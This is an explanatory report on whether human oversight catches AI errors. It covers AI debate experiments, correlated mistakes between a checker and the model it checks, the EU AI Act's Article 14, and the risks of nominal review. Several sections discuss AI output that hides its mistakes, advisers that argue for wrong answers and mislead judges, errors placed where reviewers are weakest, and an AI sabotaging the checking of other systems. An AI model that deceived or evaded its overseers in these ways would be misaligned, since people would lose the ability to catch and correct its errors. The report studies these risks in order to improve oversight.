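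The October 2026 paper by Carro and colleagues used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, and topics most people know little about, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). Each of the 507 participants judged one case. Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while a single adviser again produced no gain.

Debate greatly improved the human judges' accuracy in the main debate condition, from below the 50% expected from guessing to 57.6%. The percentages imply about 92 judges, so the final score has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 47% to 68% and is not clearly above chance. Even after debate, the judges were far less accurate than the five commercial models tested as judges, which were right 85% to 93% of the time before they read any debate.

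Combining several people's judgments worked better. Votes weighted by each judge's confidence were right 45.8% of the time before a debate and 65.3% after it. Letting judges discuss the case with one another brought no further improvement.

Debate did not help in the fact-checking experiment by Jain and colleagues, where participants read two opposing AI assessments and did no better than unaided people, whether the AI's original verdict was right or wrong. Each assessment was a single written argument about a sentence on which the AI was already unsure, while the debates in the other two experiments had three rounds. Debate may help only when it has several rounds or when the debaters know the subject well.

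### When the checker makes the same mistakes

An AI assistant improves oversight only if it catches errors that the person would have missed. Suppose a reviewer and an assistant each catch 60% of errors, and the reviewer acts on every correct warning. If their misses are independent, together they catch 84%. If their misses have a correlation of .5, they catch 72%, and if they miss the same errors, they catch 60%.

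An assistant from the same model family as the AI under review is likely to make some of the same mistakes, because developers often train related models on similar data with similar methods. If a model gives a wrong answer because it learned a legal rule incorrectly, a copy of it may approve the answer for the same reason.

Several results fit the concern that AI guidance may share the mistakes of the answers it is meant to help people check. In the second study by Recchia and colleagues, for example, the same model wrote both the answers and the guidance, and the guidance didn't help people check the answers. But shared mistakes can't fully explain this result, because experts found at least one helpful suggestion for every wrong answer.

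In Litvak's test, combining all the AI tools raised the number of planted errors caught from 71 to 93. Every tool missed the same seven errors, all of which Litvak had made by deleting information from a paper. More tools of the same kind might never catch such errors.

Carro and colleagues compared panels of seven AI judges, giving each judge a true or false belief about the subject. The scores are therefore weak evidence of the models' usual accuracy. When all the judges were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, accuracy fell from 50.9% to 48.1% after they discussed a debate. On panels drawn from five different models, it rose from 58.3% to 64.3%. Among the copies, judges in the minority abandoned right answers 16.5% of the time and wrong answers 8.6% of the time. On the mixed panels, the rates were 11.1% for right answers and 27.8% for wrong ones. The judges on the mixed panels also had different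 simulated personalities, which may explain part of the difference.

When the AI judges received no planted beliefs, debate lowered Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy from 85.3% to 79.0%. The debaters were also Claude models, and none of the commercial judges from other developers lost more than two points. This is weak evidence that judges may do worse when they share a model family with the debaters, since the drop was not statistically significant and only one judge came from the debaters' family. A direct test would compare how many errors human reviewers catch when their AI assistant is from the same family as the AI under review and when it is from a different one.

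### When the output is misleading

In most team experiments, the AI tries to give the right answer, and its mistakes often leave signs such as contradictions or low confidence. But an AI might produce output that hides its mistakes, either because its training rewarded answers that looked good to human raters or because it pursues a goal of its own.

Methods that depend on those signs could then fail. In the first study by Recchia and colleagues, people often succeeded by catching the chatbot in a contradiction, but the researchers warn that this would not work against a competent deceiver. Dividing cases by the AI's confidence, as Jain and colleagues did, would be even riskier, because a model could keep false claims from human reviewers by giving them high confidence.

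The experiment by Rahman and colleagues shows what a misleading adviser can do. The average accuracy with a single adviser hardly changed, but separating the sessions by whether the adviser argued for the right answer reveals two large and opposite effects:

| Adviser's position | Sessions | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 218 | 62% | 84% |
| Wrong | 230 | 61% | 37% |

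Of the judges who started with the right answer and had an adviser argue against it, half gave it up. If the adviser had been right 90% of the time and judges had reacted the same way, average accuracy would have been 79%. The team would have looked successful, even though misleading advice would have done just as much damage when it occurred.

More persuasive models may make the problem worse. Recchia and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Khan and colleagues in which judges agreed more often with stronger advisers and became less accurate as a result. Experts can be misled too. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) cites a 2020 study in which dermatologists became less accurate when they saw an AI's wrong answer.

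A misleading AI could also make its errors where the reviewer is least likely to catch them, so the lowest detection rate matters more than the average for this kind of risk. Suppose a reviewer catches 90% of errors in one half of the work and 30% in the other, for an average of 60%. If all the errors are in the half with the 30% rate, the expected loss in the opening example is 1.42 instead of 0.82.

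These experiments differ from real deception because the models argued for false answers on the experimenters' instructions. A model that misleads people without being told to might be better or worse at it. But the experiments are still more informative about the danger of deception than tests in which the AI always tries to help.

### What European law requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. According to the National Law Review, these include systems used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Others are parts of regulated products such as medical devices.

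The current text, published as the European Commission's *Article 14*, requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Depending on the circumstances, the people assigned to oversight must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for problems
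- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard or reverse its output
- intervene or bring the system to a safe stop

When a system identifies people remotely by their faces or other physical traits, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Some uses in policing, migration, border control and asylum are exempt.

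None of this applies yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, partly because the technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* timeline, the rules for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products start on 2 August 2028. FPF's *EU AI Act Timeline* (2026) also lists a deadline of August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

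Article 14 of the EU AI Act doesn't require anyone to measure whether human oversight works. It uses the word "effectively" but sets no minimum rate for detecting errors and doesn't require a test with human overseers. Other parts of the Act cover the accuracy of the system itself, but the overseer of an accurate system can still miss its remaining errors.

The missing standards could fill this gap, because companies that follow the EU's official standards are presumed to comply with the corresponding rules. By October 2026, only one standard had appeared, on quality management, and the rest were still in development.

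Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, describe two ways auditors could check compliance. They could use a checklist to check, for instance, whether there is a stop button and whether overseers have been told about automation bias. Or they could run an empirical test, in which overseers monitor the system for a set time and auditors record whether the overseers notice bad outputs, intervene when necessary and override the decisions they should.

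The checklist is cheap, but oversight that doesn't work could still pass it. The warnings in the fact-checking experiment would have satisfied an item about automation bias, but people still relied too much on the AI's verdicts. Empirical tests are more convincing but expensive, and results from a hospital may not apply to a bank. Testers may also have to repeat them whenever the AI or the staff changes. For some harms, such as unfair decisions, people disagree about which outputs count as errors, so any detection rate would be disputed.

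Langer and colleagues suggest using a checklist, plus an empirical test when the checklist gives no clear answer. Requiring some testing wherever missed errors are severe would be safer, because a badly designed checklist can give a clear but wrong answer.

### Keeping a human who lowers accuracy

The case for a reviewer who lowers average accuracy is especially strong when the AI can cause rare disasters. Suppose an AI makes a catastrophic error once in 100,000 cases, and a reviewer would catch 60% of such errors while wrongly overriding 2% of correct decisions. Ignoring the time and money spent on review, the reviewer is worth having if a catastrophe does more than about 3,300 times as much harm as a wrong override. That is a reasonable assumption if the catastrophe is a fatal accident and a wrong override causes a short delay. But a trial of 10,000 cases would have about a 90% chance of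 containing no catastrophic errors, and the reviewer would then appear only to do harm.

Authority to stop the system is also valuable, because it limits how many errors a fault can cause. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* distinguishes people who approve each decision ("in the loop") from those who monitor the system and handle exceptions ("on the loop") and those who set its aims and review overall results ("over the loop"). Suppose an update raises the error rate from 2% to 10% in a system that makes 1,000 decisions a day. That adds 80 errors a day, so stopping the system after three days instead of 30 prevents 2,160 errors. The person who stops it may never correct an individual decision, so their oversight should be measured by how quickly they notice the problem and act.

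Accountability doesn't depend on accuracy in the same way. If an AI refuses someone a loan, they may want a person who can explain the decision, reconsider it and take responsibility for it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* sets two conditions for this kind of control. The system must respond to human reasons, and its behavior must be traceable to a person who understood it and could influence it.

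Jain and colleagues add that human judgment is needed to establish what people want, and that a capable AI might sabotage the checking of other AI systems. These are good reasons to keep people involved somewhere in the process, but not necessarily to have a person approve every decision. The researchers expect people's role to change, for example to writing the rules that AI checkers apply.

None of these arguments supports oversight in name only. A reviewer who has to approve 2,000 decisions in an eight-hour day has about 14 seconds for each, which is rarely enough to understand a case. If that reviewer approves everything, the expected loss in the opening example stays at 2.0, and the reviewer's wages add to it.

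Nominal oversight can also do harm. If managers believe someone is catching the errors, they may use a weaker AI or give it more important work. If the reviewer catches nothing, raising the AI's error rate from 2% to 3% would raise the loss to 3.0. Removing that reviewer would at least make it obvious that nobody is checking. When something goes wrong, the organization can also blame the reviewer, who had no realistic chance of preventing it.

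How often people override an AI doesn't show whether they catch its errors. The reviewer in the opening example overrides about 3% of decisions and catches 60% of the errors. Someone who rejected 3% of decisions at random would have about the same override rate but would catch 3% of the errors. Planting a few errors among the decisions and counting how many each reviewer catches would soon distinguish the two.
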